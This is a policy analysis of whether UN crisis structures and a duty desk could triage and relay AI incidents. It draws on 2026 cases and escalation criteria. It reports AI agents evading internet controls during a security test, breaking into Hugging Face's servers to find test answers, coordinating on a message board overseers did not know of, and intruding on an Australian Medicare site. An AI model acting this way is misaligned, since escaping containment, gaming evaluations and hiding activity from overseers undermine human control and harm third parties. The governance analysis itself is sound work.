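The current policy appears to date from 19 March 2018, but neither its text nor any later version seems to be public. The best available guide is the *Policy on the Organizational Resilience Management System (ORMS)* (2021) of the UN Chief Executives Board, which consists of the heads of the UN's organisations. The ORMS policy cites the 2018 policy as the source of its definition of a crisis. Under that definition, an event is a crisis if its magnitude, complexity or potential gravity creates an exceptional risk to UN staff, premises or assets, or an exceptional threat to the functioning of a UN organisation or to the implementation of its mandate. Any one of these is enough, but the definition does not mention humanitarian harm or human rights.

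The board approved this policy to keep the UN working through disruptions, which may explain why the definition is mostly about the UN itself. The full 2018 policy may cover harm to the public in more detail.

Whether an AI incident counts as a crisis depends largely on what it means to threaten a UN organisation's mandate. On a narrow reading, the event must stop the organisation from doing its job, as when the World Food Programme cannot pay the shops that supply refugees. This reading fits the rest of the definition better than a broad one, since everything else in it concerns the UN's own operations. One could read it more broadly and argue that any widespread hospital failure threatens the mandate of the World Health Organization, which exists to improve health. But almost every large disaster would then qualify, and the word "exceptional" would exclude very little.

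### Three cases

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents running on those models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems, largely to look for answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

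The second incident to come to light happened before the first. Before dawn on 19 June in Australia (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said that the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no sign of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

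In a more serious case, the trouble at the payment processor spreads. By Sunday evening, hospitals in the same three countries have lost the systems they use to check prescriptions and order supplies. None of the countries hosts a peacekeeping mission.

| Test | Hugging Face | Medicare website | Invented outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk to UN staff or premises** | No sign of any | No sign of any | Possible, if staff need hospital care |
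| **Threat to a UN field presence** | No sign of any | No sign of any | Possible, if UN offices cannot pay suppliers |
| **Threat to its mandate** | No sign of any | No sign of any | Possible, if aid programmes rely on the failed payments |
| **Humanitarian impact** | No sign of any | No sign of any | Yes |
| **Serious rights violations** | No sign of any | No sign of any | Unlikely from a malfunction alone |
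| **Crisis under the 2019 list?** | No | No | Yes, if at least one of the possible effects is exceptional |
| **Crisis under the definition quoted in 2021?** | No | No | Only if the outage also gravely affects the UN |

Under both definitions, oddly, whether the invented outage counts as a crisis could depend on how it affects the UN's own work. Harm to patients counts as only one feature on the 2019 list, however many patients are harmed, so the decision could depend on whether a UN office can pay for its fuel. In a poor country with large aid programmes, a failure of this size would almost certainly disrupt some UN work. A wealthy country that relies heavily on card payments might suffer more, yet the outage might still not qualify because the UN does little there.

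If hospitals were failing in three countries, officials would probably find a way around this, perhaps by treating the 2019 list as illustrative or reading "mandate" broadly. But they shouldn't have to spend the first hour arguing over wording, and a government that didn't want the UN involved could use the same wording to object.

The two real incidents fall well short of both definitions. They also weren't AI emergencies in Truby's sense, because neither threatened severe harm that a country could not handle alone. Still, OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and other developers would have had good reason to want to know about it quickly. The UN's definitions barely cover events that matter mainly because a worse one could follow.

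Whether an AI incident counts as a crisis matters less for a duty desk than for convening the Crisis Management Team. Missions already send Flash Reports to the Watch Room about election results and other events that aren't crises. The Secretary-General could let the Watch Room relay AI alerts without deciding whether each one is a crisis.

### Where the time went at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI, the first warnings came weeks before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission, and also saw activity on a message board that agents had improvised. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The people leading the response did not know the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its tests, and by 8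 July the agents were back on the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI failed to recognize and act on several warning signs. More than six weeks passed between the late-May observations and the break-in. A UN desk could not have shortened that period, because OpenAI had not yet realized it had anything to report.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company knew an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model powered it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) explains. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own networks. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July, and its staff linked the activity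 to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

The four days from 16 to 20 July are the best argument for a relay in either incident. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. A desk with a contact at every large AI developer could have asked each one to search its logs for traffic to Hugging Face on the weekend of 11 July. OpenAI's staff could also have read the public disclosure and checked without being asked. A telephone call is harder to overlook than a news story, but nobody can know how much of the four days it would have saved, if any.

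### Where the time went in Australia

The Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages about the Medicare incident in parliament on 23 November. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on them, makes it possible to work out how long each stage took:

| Stage | Dates in 2026, Australian time | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
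| From that record to OpenAI's e-mail | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the e-mail to somebody reading it | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| From then until the national cyber agency heard | 11 to 15 September | About 4 days |
| From then until the prime minister's office heard | 15 to 19 September | About 4 days |

OpenAI was therefore responsible for 83 of the 92 days between the access and the prime minister's office learning of it. It may not have known about the incident for up to 54 of those days, and it found the incident while reviewing billions of training and test runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before giving notice, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian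 inquiry*. He accepted that it should have given notice much sooner, even with partial information.

A UN relay could have helped only after OpenAI decided to tell somebody. OpenAI sent its e-mail at 2.42 a.m. to an address where the public reports security flaws. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, has a cyber security centre that works around the clock, but its staff checked that inbox once a day. If OpenAI had instead called a UN desk that had the right Australian number, the national cyber agency might have heard within an hour instead of five and a half days later. That improvement is real but small compared with the 83 days, and OpenAI could have achieved it by phoning the Australian agency itself.

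Some of the later delay came from a judgement about severity. Services Australia spent two working days confirming the flaw, took the website offline on the evening of 15 September and rated the incident as low impact. Officials who believe an incident is minor may reasonably wait for a scheduled meeting before briefing a minister. A faster message from New York might not have changed that rating.

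More worryingly, Australia has had an AI Safety Institute since early 2026, but Services Australia had still not contacted it about the incident when somebody in the minister's office asked on 19 September. The agency's security chief replied that his staff had focused on the incident as a cyber problem. An AI alert could also fail to reach AI specialists in other countries if the UN's only contacts there were cyber officials.

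### When a few hours would matter

A supporter of a UN desk can reply that these delays made little difference because the incidents did little harm. If an incident spread quickly, a delay of a few hours might matter more than the 83-day delay in Australia did.

The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this reply. By 12 July, a day after getting in, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers and had taken credentials from machines in four regions. They were trying to pass a test, but if they had been deleting data or shutting down services, a warning on Monday morning would have come too late to prevent much of the damage. In the payments case, another processor that leased the same AI agent could revoke the agent's credentials soon after a call at four in the morning, but by breakfast the processor's own routing rules might have changed.

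The reply assumes that somebody has already recognised the incident and is willing to report it. In both real cases, those two steps took most of the time. But companies may get better at both. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had introduced immediate notification of affected parties, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If OpenAI and its competitors start reporting within hours, an inbox checked once a day could cause the longest remaining delay. A fast relay would then be much more useful than it would have been in the summer of 2026.

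### What the Secretary-General can order inside the UN

The Secretary-General can change how his staff handle a crisis without a vote of member states. In January 2017, Guterres issued a note on information management and crisis arrangements that gave UNOCC a central role. Hattotuwa (2017), in *CiMAG Stocktaking 2017 2018*, credited the note with galvanising the UN system, though he was enthusiastic about such reforms and worked for a foundation that had long promoted them. A similar internal instruction could make severe harm to the public a sufficient reason to convene senior officials.

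The Secretary-General can also choose who leads the response. Under the 2017 arrangements described by the UN Communications Group, the political department and a regional development official would jointly lead in a country without a UN mission. The security department led in major security incidents, the World Health Organization in health emergencies and the human rights office in grave violations. Nobody was assigned to lead on cyber incidents or AI. In exceptional circumstances, the Secretary-General could oversee the response himself or assign it to his deputy or somebody in his Executive Office.

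The UN's response to COVID-19 is the closest precedent for putting a technical body in charge. In draft terms for activating the crisis policy, the United Nations (2020) named the World Health Organization as the lead and the head of its emergencies programme, Michael Ryan, as Crisis Manager. The team included bodies responsible for aviation, shipping, food and finance. UNOCC shared the secretariat with the World Health Organization and OCHA, and the team was to review weekly whether the UN still needed the special arrangements.

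A team for the invented outage could look much the same, with the World Bank advising on payments and the World Health Organization on hospitals. The lead would be harder to choose. In the pandemic, the World Health Organization had its own emergency staff and decades of experience with epidemics, but ODET has nothing comparable. An AI failure also might not meet the narrow definition of a crisis, which the pandemic met because it endangered UN staff almost everywhere.

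### Article 99 and good offices

Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. He does not have to show that the event meets the UN's definition of a crisis. He could use the article if the three governments in the payments case began to suspect a rival state of attacking them and moved towards retaliation. The case for using it would be weaker if everybody accepted that the malfunction was an accident, even if it had closed a large number of pharmacies.

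Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring a matter before the Security Council but does not oblige the Council to act. Guterres invoked it over Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire. The United States or China could likewise veto a resolution about an AI incident. Council meetings are also slow and very public, which makes them a poor way to tell a bank to revoke an AI agent's credentials. Article 99 is better suited to keeping a dispute between states from getting worse after the warnings have gone out.

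The Secretary-General can do some of that work more quietly through his good offices, which means using the standing and impartiality of his position to carry messages or mediate. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, U Thant wrote to both Kennedy and Khrushchev to propose a pause, without waiting for the Security Council to ask him. In the payments case, Guterres could call the government of the developer's country himself if its contacts did not answer. The government could refuse to help, but he could ask without a vote or a public accusation.

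### The Pact for the Future and the missing emergency platform

Guterres had wanted a more formal arrangement for very large emergencies. He proposed an "emergency platform" in 2021 and set out the details in a 2023 policy brief. The platform would have been a set of agreed procedures, not a permanent body, that he could activate during a "complex global shock" to bring together governments, UN organisations, companies and others. His examples of such shocks included large-scale disruption in cyberspace and the loss of global digital connectivity, so a severe AI failure could have qualified.

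Some governments worried that the platform would weaken the UN's existing bodies or intrude on national sovereignty. Early drafts of the Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, would have asked the Secretary-General to prepare procedures for such platforms, but the final text left the platform out. In Action 54, governments supported the Secretary-General's role in convening states and coordinating the international system during crises. They asked him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to complex global shocks, within his existing authority and in consultation with them. No standing arrangement of the kind he proposed appears to have followed.

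The Pact therefore gives him political backing to convene people, but no new power over governments or companies and no automatic trigger for AI. To count as a complex global shock, an event must severely disrupt a significant proportion of countries and of the world's population, and affect several sectors. The invented outage affects several sectors but only three countries, so it would probably not qualify unless it spread much further.

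The UN Secretary-General can still assemble a group for a particular emergency without waiting for an emergency platform. In March 2022, within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he set up the Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance. An AI emergency might allow him only hours, so he would need to have chosen the members and collected their night-time phone numbers beforehand.

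## Whether generalist duty staff can handle a technical alert

UNOCC seems to recruit its Watch Room officers mainly for their political knowledge and crisis experience. They know how to take an urgent call and whom to wake. Few are likely to know how a faulty AI agent might move from one bank to another, so whether they can handle a technical alert depends largely on how soon after the first call someone needs that knowledge.

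### Whom UNOCC recruits

In December 2025 UNOCC was looking for a mid-level officer to work in the Watch Room. According to the United Nations' *POLITICAL AFFAIRS OFFICER* (2025), applicants needed an advanced degree in political science, history, international relations, journalism or a related field, and at least five years of work in an area such as law, security or conflict resolution. They also needed a year in an operations room or situation centre and a year of data analytics and digital mapping, but did not need any knowledge of computer security or AI.

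This was only one six-month post, but other notices for the Watch Room look much the same. For a junior post that runs to the end of 2026, UNOCC accepts the same degrees and requires direct experience of supporting crisis management, but it does not require a background in data analysis. The United Nations' undated notice *ASSOCIATE POLITICAL AFFAIRS OFFICER* describes another junior post, with twelve-hour shifts that alternate between day and night. The officer maintains a confidential database of contact details for UN leaders and connects calls on request. A supervisor trains the shift staff, but the United Nations' undated notice *POLITICAL AFFAIRS OFFICER* lists politics, economics, law and public administration as suitable degrees for that job too. The supervisor could teach staff to use an AI checklist, but someone else would have to write it.

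UNOCC also has staff with more technical backgrounds, but they don't appear to answer the phone at night. In April 2025 the UN wanted the head of UNOCC's research unit to have two years of experience in data analysis, and counted training in data science as an advantage. The UN's undated *Data Analysis and Digital Solutions Assistant* describes a support post for someone with seven years of experience in information management, data science or similar work. UNOPS, the UN's project services agency, recruited someone to work inside UNOCC for UN Global Pulse, the data innovation office. These staff could help the Watch Room prepare, for instance by building a searchable log of calls. But finding patterns in data is a very different skill from working out why an AI agent has rewritten a payment processor's routing rules.

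Vacancy notices give minimum requirements, so some officers surely exceed them. A history graduate, for example, may have spent years on cyber policy. But a 24-hour desk can't count on that officer being on shift when an alert arrives.

### Eight questions about an AI incident

How much technical knowledge triage takes is easier to judge with a concrete set of questions. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, developed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They drew on AI laws and on practice in public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety. An assessor works through the criteria in order, as in a flowchart. Put as questions, they are:

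1. Did an AI system contribute to the incident, and how confident can the assessor be of that?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as they may for military uses?
3. Has an AI system helped somebody with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons? Have a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, left the developer's hands? Has the developer lost control of the system?
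4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. Could permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response. "Alert" means that they should share information or help a country that lacks capacity. "Discard" means that the incident needs no international response. "Alert" here is one of these outcomes, but elsewhere it means the message that a desk sends on.

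The assessor uses the first two questions to discard incidents in which AI played no part or which the rules exclude. If an incident involves any of the dangers in the third question, the assessor escalates it immediately, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified for escalation because OpenAI had lost control of its agents, although the incident met neither of the UN's definitions of a crisis.

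The assessor treats incidents with a shared root cause as one larger incident, so several small harms can add up to a serious one. Harm at level four ("severe") or five ("catastrophic") leads to escalation if countries have to contain it together. A less harmful incident that crosses borders gets an "alert", as does a near miss that points to a wider weakness.

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible criteria, and some of those they dropped would have been hard for a duty officer to apply. They dropped the intentions of whoever caused the incident because assessors can rarely establish them during triage. In the payments case, the officer would therefore not have to decide whether the agent had malfunctioned or a thief had stolen its credentials. They also dropped the affected sector, arguing that a severe incident deserves the same escalation whether it hits banks or hospitals.

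### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. They classed five as "escalate":

- a cyber-espionage campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool against critical infrastructure in several countries
- the sexualised images that users made with Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour
- psychological harm among people who use chatbots
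- a Russian influence campaign that used AI to write fake news articles
- a network of more than 280 websites that planted Russian disinformation where AI developers would collect it as training data

Two of the five cases got an "alert". In one, security researchers had found an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the other, a coding agent had publicly attacked a volunteer who rejected its work. Gomez and colleagues discarded the other three. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in an alleged ricin plot in India. The Israeli military's targeting systems fell under the exclusion for military uses. In the last case, OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, but AI was involved only as a missed chance to detect the danger.

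The test shows that people can apply the criteria to real events, but not that the verdicts are right. The team that wrote the criteria also chose and judged the incidents, without an independent set of correct answers. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They considered what evidence would have been available at different times, but worked from written accounts rather than live calls.

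Two of the escalations, the Grok images and the psychological harm, are particularly awkward for a duty desk because neither reached level four in any single category of harm. Both scored three in several categories, and the scale had no rule for adding those scores. Gomez and colleagues escalated both after considering the harm in aggregate. That seems sensible, but an officer who followed the scale literally would have stopped at a lower outcome. A tired generalist using the scale will sometimes get stuck, since even its designers had to go beyond it.

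The ricin case was discarded because AI involvement was unconfirmed, even though Truby's definition of an AI emergency covers suspected cases. The first question allows for degrees of confidence, so the UN could tell its officers to let any credible suspicion through. Without that instruction, a cautious officer might discard the payments case too.

A generalist officer with a degree in journalism or international relations may also be better at recognising an influence campaign than an engineer who can read an agent's logs. The Russian campaign came to light through national intelligence, journalism and independent checks of the media. Gomez and colleagues think that even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed it.

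### The payments case, question by question

Suppose the duty officer has the eight questions on a card when the national cyber agency calls at four in the morning.

| Question | What the caller can say | Could a generalist answer it from a checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's role** | The agent's credentials appear beside some of the changes | Yes, as "suspected" |
| **Exclusions** | The systems are civilian | Yes |
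| **Immediate dangers** | Nobody knows whether the developer still controls the agent | Only if the caller finds out |
| **Shared cause** | Other processors may lease the same agent | No |
| **Kind of harm** | People cannot pay by card, and some cannot get medicine | Yes |
| **Severity** | Pharmacies in one country have stopped dispensing | Partly, if the scale uses numbers |
| **Containment** | Payments are failing in three countries | Yes for the spread, no for how to stop it |
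| **Permanent damage** | The engineers may be able to restore the old routing rules | No |
| **Near miss** | Harm has already occurred | Yes, but not whether other systems share the weakness |

The easy answers are enough for the officer to reach an "alert", because somebody credible suspects an AI system and the harm has crossed borders. That would justify telling the three governments and asking others to check their own banks. Whether to escalate depends on how severe the harm is and what it takes to contain it. To answer those questions, the officer needs help from people who understand the agent and how banks settle payments, and one person may not know both.

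Criteria with numerical thresholds could let the duty officer do some of the specialist's work. EU rules for financial companies classify computer incidents partly by whether they affect more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients, last longer than 24 hours, or hit at least two member states. A generalist could ask for any of those figures. The EU's AI Act instead refers to "serious harm to a person's health" and to breaches of the law on fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues think even AI developers cannot measure these reliably from their own data.

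Numerical thresholds can also be too high. California's law on frontier AI uses thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The payments case would be far below both at four in the morning. So would an example from Gomez and colleagues, a breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm. A UN checklist would need lower thresholds for passing on a warning than for convening senior officials.

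### How the nuclear desk brings in specialists

The Soviet Union was slow to admit the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. By September, states had agreed on the early notification convention that some AI proposals now take as a model. Under the convention, a government can warn the countries at risk directly or through the IAEA, but it must notify the agency either way. The government gives the time, exact location and nature of the accident, and adds further information as it becomes available. It can report an assumed cause, so it need not finish investigating first. The contact points that governments name, and the agency's own, must be available at all times.

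The agency's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna receives these notifications. In 2024 the IAEA said the centre had 29 permanent experts and more than 200 others on standby for a major emergency. The centre is open around the clock but goes into full operation only if a report meets set criteria, such as the declaration of an emergency at a nuclear power plant. Most of the specialists are therefore not needed until someone has checked the report against those criteria.

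An Emergency Response Manager handles the first messages and can bring in colleagues who know about reactors, radiation or natural hazards. On New Year's Day 2024, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Ishikawa in Japan, a country with many nuclear plants. The manager in Vienna received a message about it just over an hour later. A nuclear emergency manager knows which questions to ask about the nearest power stations, even when the message reports an earthquake rather than a nuclear accident.

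The manager works for a nuclear agency, so even the first person to deal with a message knows the subject reasonably well. This is an advantage over the Watch Room, where an officer who asks a colleague for help is more likely to find an expert on Sudan than one on AI agents.

The IAEA has also had decades to work out its procedures. It says it revised its operations manual after the 2012 edition partly because of what it had learned from exchanging information during incidents and exercises. A new AI desk would start without those lessons, whether the UN staffed it with generalists or specialists.

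### How governments report outbreaks

In the World Health Organization's system, more of the assessment happens before the call. The International Health Regulations require each country to have a National Focal Point, an office that the organisation can reach at all times. When an unusual outbreak appears, the country's own health authorities use a flowchart in Annex 2 of the regulations to decide whether it is serious enough to report.

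A few diseases bypass most of the flowchart. They include smallpox, SARS and human influenza caused by a new subtype, and a government must report even a single case. Gomez and colleagues modelled their list of immediate dangers on this rule. For most other events, the authorities ask:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
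4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the Focal Point must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of the assessment. Under the regulations, national authorities should be able to assess urgent events within 48 hours, so a notification could arrive three days after they received the first report and still be on time. That would be far too late in an AI emergency that spread within hours.

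The questions would work quite well for AI. In the payments case, a generalist could say, without knowing the cause, that the harm is serious and that the event is unusual and has already spread. The health rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

But health officials answer these questions with the help of doctors and laboratories, so the simple form works because much of the difficult assessment has already been done. A laboratory can test for smallpox, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a developer has lost control of an AI agent. If national AI institutes or cyber agencies assessed AI incidents before calling New York, Watch Room staff would need much less expertise. Countries without such bodies would send rougher reports, and duty staff would need more help from a UN specialist to assess them.

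Ortega's plan for companies would move the technical judgement even earlier. A provider would have to set out in advance the claims its system's safety depends on, so it could name the failed claim in its report. A duty officer would understand "we said this system could not help an amateur break into a bank, and it just did" without knowing how the company had tested it. The plan is so far only a proposal for US law.

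### An expert at the desk or an expert within reach

The IAEA is a fair example for people who want a specialist desk, because its first responders already know the field. But people who would split the work can also cite it, because even this specialist desk does not try to keep all the expertise it might need on duty. The agency has about seven times as many people on standby as it has permanent experts at the centre.

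The health system gives more support to splitting the work, since the office that sends a notification need not be the one that investigates the outbreak. But it does not show that the Watch Room could simply telephone an outside expert. The World Health Organization employs its own epidemic experts, who are expected to answer its calls, whereas an AI safety institute in another country would have no obligation to answer the Watch Room unless it had signed an agreement.

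An expert at the desk would help most during the first conversation. Suppose the cyber agency's duty officer tells New York that the processor plans to revoke the agent's credentials. A specialist might ask whether the agent can create new ones, because if it can, revoking the old ones won't stop it. A generalist probably wouldn't think to ask, and by the time a specialist had read the generalist's notes and called back, the caller might be busy with something else.

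Some of that gap is easy to close. A specialist can write the most useful questions in advance for the officer to read from a card. Watch Room staff already connect calls for senior officials, so the officer could also add the on-call specialist to the call instead of relaying questions. The caller would then explain the problem once, to someone who could understand it.

The duty officer who takes the first call therefore does not seem to need to be an expert, provided that an expert can join within minutes and the officer is allowed to send a warning if none answers. This favours splitting the work between generalist officers and on-call specialists over building a specialist desk, at least at first. The argument would weaken if AI emergencies became frequent, because specialists who are called every night might as well work night shifts at the desk.

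The case for generalist staff would also weaken if AI emergencies usually did most of their harm in the first ten or fifteen minutes. Nobody has enough experience of such emergencies to know whether they would. But a specialist desk would struggle too, because the company and its national agency would have used up most of that time before anyone called the UN.

### False alarms

Most calls to an AI desk would probably be less serious than the caller feared, and even with a good checklist, most of the alerts passed on could be false alarms. Suppose the desk gets 200 notifications a year, of which four are real emergencies, and the checklist lets all four through and stops 90 per cent of the other 196. About 20 false alarms would still get through, so only four of the 24 alerts, or one in six, would be real.

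A specialist who spotted three-quarters of those false alarms would leave only five, so four of the nine remaining alerts would be real. Governments would be much more likely to respond to a night-time call from a desk with that record. The true figures could be quite different, but the pattern would be similar whenever real emergencies made up a small share of the calls.

The specialist could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss one of the four emergencies because it looked like a routine software fault. The desk would then be quieter, but it would miss a quarter of the emergencies it is meant to catch. A sensible rule would let the specialist downgrade a notification but not delete it. The desk could then send its own version of OCHA's "M0 – Be Aware" message.

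### Missed alarms

An officer can miss an emergency if the checklist has the wrong questions. Gomez and colleagues found that existing AI laws mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred. California's law, for example, covers the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death, injury or property damage. By then the thief may have been using the model for months. A UN checklist should therefore put questions about weapons, stolen weights and loss of control before questions about casualties.

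The Moltbook incident shows how a generalist could overlook a near miss. Researchers got into the exposed database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 e-mail addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which are digital keys that let one program use another. An officer might reasonably file this as an ordinary data breach because it had done little harm, whereas a specialist would check what the tokens gave access to. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at level two or three, and the potential harm if somebody had exploited the flaw at four or five.

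Other emergencies may first appear as several small reports. Three agencies might call on different nights about minor failures involving the same AI agent and speak to three different officers. Each officer could follow the checklist and still miss the connection. EU financial rules already require companies to add together incidents with the same root cause. The Watch Room could do something similar if every officer recorded the name of the system and its developer, and an analyst searched the log each morning. UNOCC has analysts who could probably do this during office hours. But the log would contain only what callers chose to report, so a pattern might go unnoticed until several of them called.

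Duty desks are poorly suited to slow harms. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 500,000 of its weekly users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This harm had no clear start at which an officer could have raised the alarm, it crossed borders constantly, and an emergency declared over it would never end. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such harms against a normal level and escalating when they rise unusually fast, much as banks do with fraud losses. That requires agreed definitions, a steady supply of data from companies, and an office with analysts and time.

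### Forged notifications

Someone might also call the desk with a false report, to get banks in several countries to cut off an AI agent that was working normally or to get governments to blame a company from a rival state. The call-back check would stop most strangers, and duty staff could do it without technical knowledge.

In the nuclear system, the IAEA gives its emergency contact details only to member states and relevant international organisations, to keep the channels free for emergencies. A UN desk for AI could do the same and have companies report through their governments. It would get fewer prank calls, but an engineer at a small company who found something alarming might not know whom to call.

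Calling back does not help if the caller is a real official who is mistaken or lying, or if an intruder has taken over the agency's own systems. A specialist might notice details that make no sense, such as credentials that do not match the format the agent uses. But a forger who knows the agent well could get those details right, and a government that wanted to mislead others could employ one.

| Error | Checklist | Call-back | On-call specialist |
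|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarm** | Stops many reports of local or minor trouble | Stops only those from impostors | Recognises many ordinary faults |
| **Missed alarm** | Catches the dangers it names | No help | Can recognise a near miss or a shared weakness |
| **Forged notification** | Little help, since a forger can prepare answers | Exposes most impostors | May notice details that do not fit |

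The damage from a forged notification depends on what the alert asks people to do. If the Watch Room asks banks to search their logs for an agent's credentials, a false report wastes a few hours. Telling them to disconnect the agent because of a false report could stop card payments in several countries. The Watch Room could request a search after one verified call, but wait for the developer or a second national agency to confirm the danger before recommending disconnection.

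## Whether governments and companies would notify a UN desk

A checklist and an on-call specialist would help only if someone calls the desk. No AI law or treaty appears to require governments or companies to report AI incidents to the UN Secretariat, so the desk would depend on voluntary reports. Governments have also refused more than once to fund UN offices that might learn too much about them.

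### Who finds out first

The developer or the victim usually finds out first, and each tends to see only part of what happened. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, and Services Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only from OpenAI's e-mail. In the payments case, the processor can see its routing rules change, but only the agent's developer could tell whether the same thing is happening to other customers.

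Gomez and colleagues describe a similar split in more dangerous cases. A developer might notice that its model has helped somebody with a biological weapon, or that a thief has copied a model's weights, but the harm would happen outside its systems. They would escalate such an incident before anybody is hurt because it combines three problems: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm.

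The last of these reasons is also an argument for a central desk. But the desk can combine the two halves only if the developer and the victim both report, and each has reasons not to. The developer worries about regulators and lawsuits, and the victim worries about looking careless to its customers.

### Whom the law requires them to tell

Existing AI laws send reports to the authorities of the place that passed the law:

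| Law | Who must report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the code of practice, two days for the worst damage to critical infrastructure and five for serious cyber breaches |
| **California's SB 53** | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a police or safety agency if lives are at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
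| **New York's RAISE Act** | Large AI developers | State authorities | 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must show in another way that they meet the Act's binding duties, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. China's regulations also require incident reporting. Chinese guidance from 2025 sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and the national emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. However, China's system is built to inform Chinese authorities.

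Many incidents would not trigger these duties, because the laws mostly require a report only after confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues found one full exception in the EU and Californian laws, California's rule on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. They also found a partial exception for fundamental rights in the EU Act. The agents that broke into Hugging Face might have triggered the Californian rule, depending on whether their methods count as deception. The Medicare intrusion hurt nobody, so it probably met none of California's other triggers.

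A regulator that receives a report could pass it to a UN desk, but the law may not provide for that. California's law, for example, lets state officials send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention the UN or foreign governments.

Many countries may have no report to pass on. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found a clear gap in exchanging risk information across borders. The assessment used only public information, up to the end of August 2026, so it could have missed confidential arrangements.

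Existing nuclear and health treaties would still apply if an AI system caused a radiation leak or an outbreak, but those reports go to specialised agencies in Vienna and Geneva. Governments can choose whether to use the UN's cyber directory.

Any country could require its regulator to forward reports of serious cross-border incidents to the UN, without waiting for a treaty. A country with no large AI company would seldom have anything to forward. The EU might be the most useful place to start, because the AI Act also covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. The AI Office could therefore learn of an incident at an American company and warn the UN even if the US government did not. The Act's confidentiality rules would probably limit that warning to a summary.

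### What governments said in autumn 2026

On 22 September, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The next day, his science adviser Michael Kratsios told a Security Council meeting convened by France that the Council and similar bodies should share best practices that help countries build their own capacity, not establish a "global regulatory scheme". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to The Indian Express.

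A desk that only forwards messages doesn't regulate anyone, so Kratsios's objection does not strictly apply to it. American officials could treat a shared contact list as one of the best practices he recommended. But they would probably ask what the desk might become in a few years, because some people have proposed a UN agency for AI.

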